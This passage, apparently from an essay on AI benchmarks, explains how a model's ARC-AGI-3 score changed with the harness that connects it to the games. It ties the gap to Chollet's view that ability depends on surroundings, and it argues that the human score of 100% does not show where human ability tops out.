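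The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it can remember. The model got the lower score with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and the higher score with features that OpenAI had designed for managing long sequences of information. This result fits well with Chollet's view that ability depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, since the same model went from failing more than a third of the test to almost completing it. But the new surroundings were only software, which a company can improve much faster than a society can build schools or laboratories.

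The foundation made the ARC-AGI-3 games so that people could solve them, so the human score of 100% doesn't show that people handle new situations as well as possible. Measuring how far human ability falls short would require games that people fail but that are proven to have a solution.
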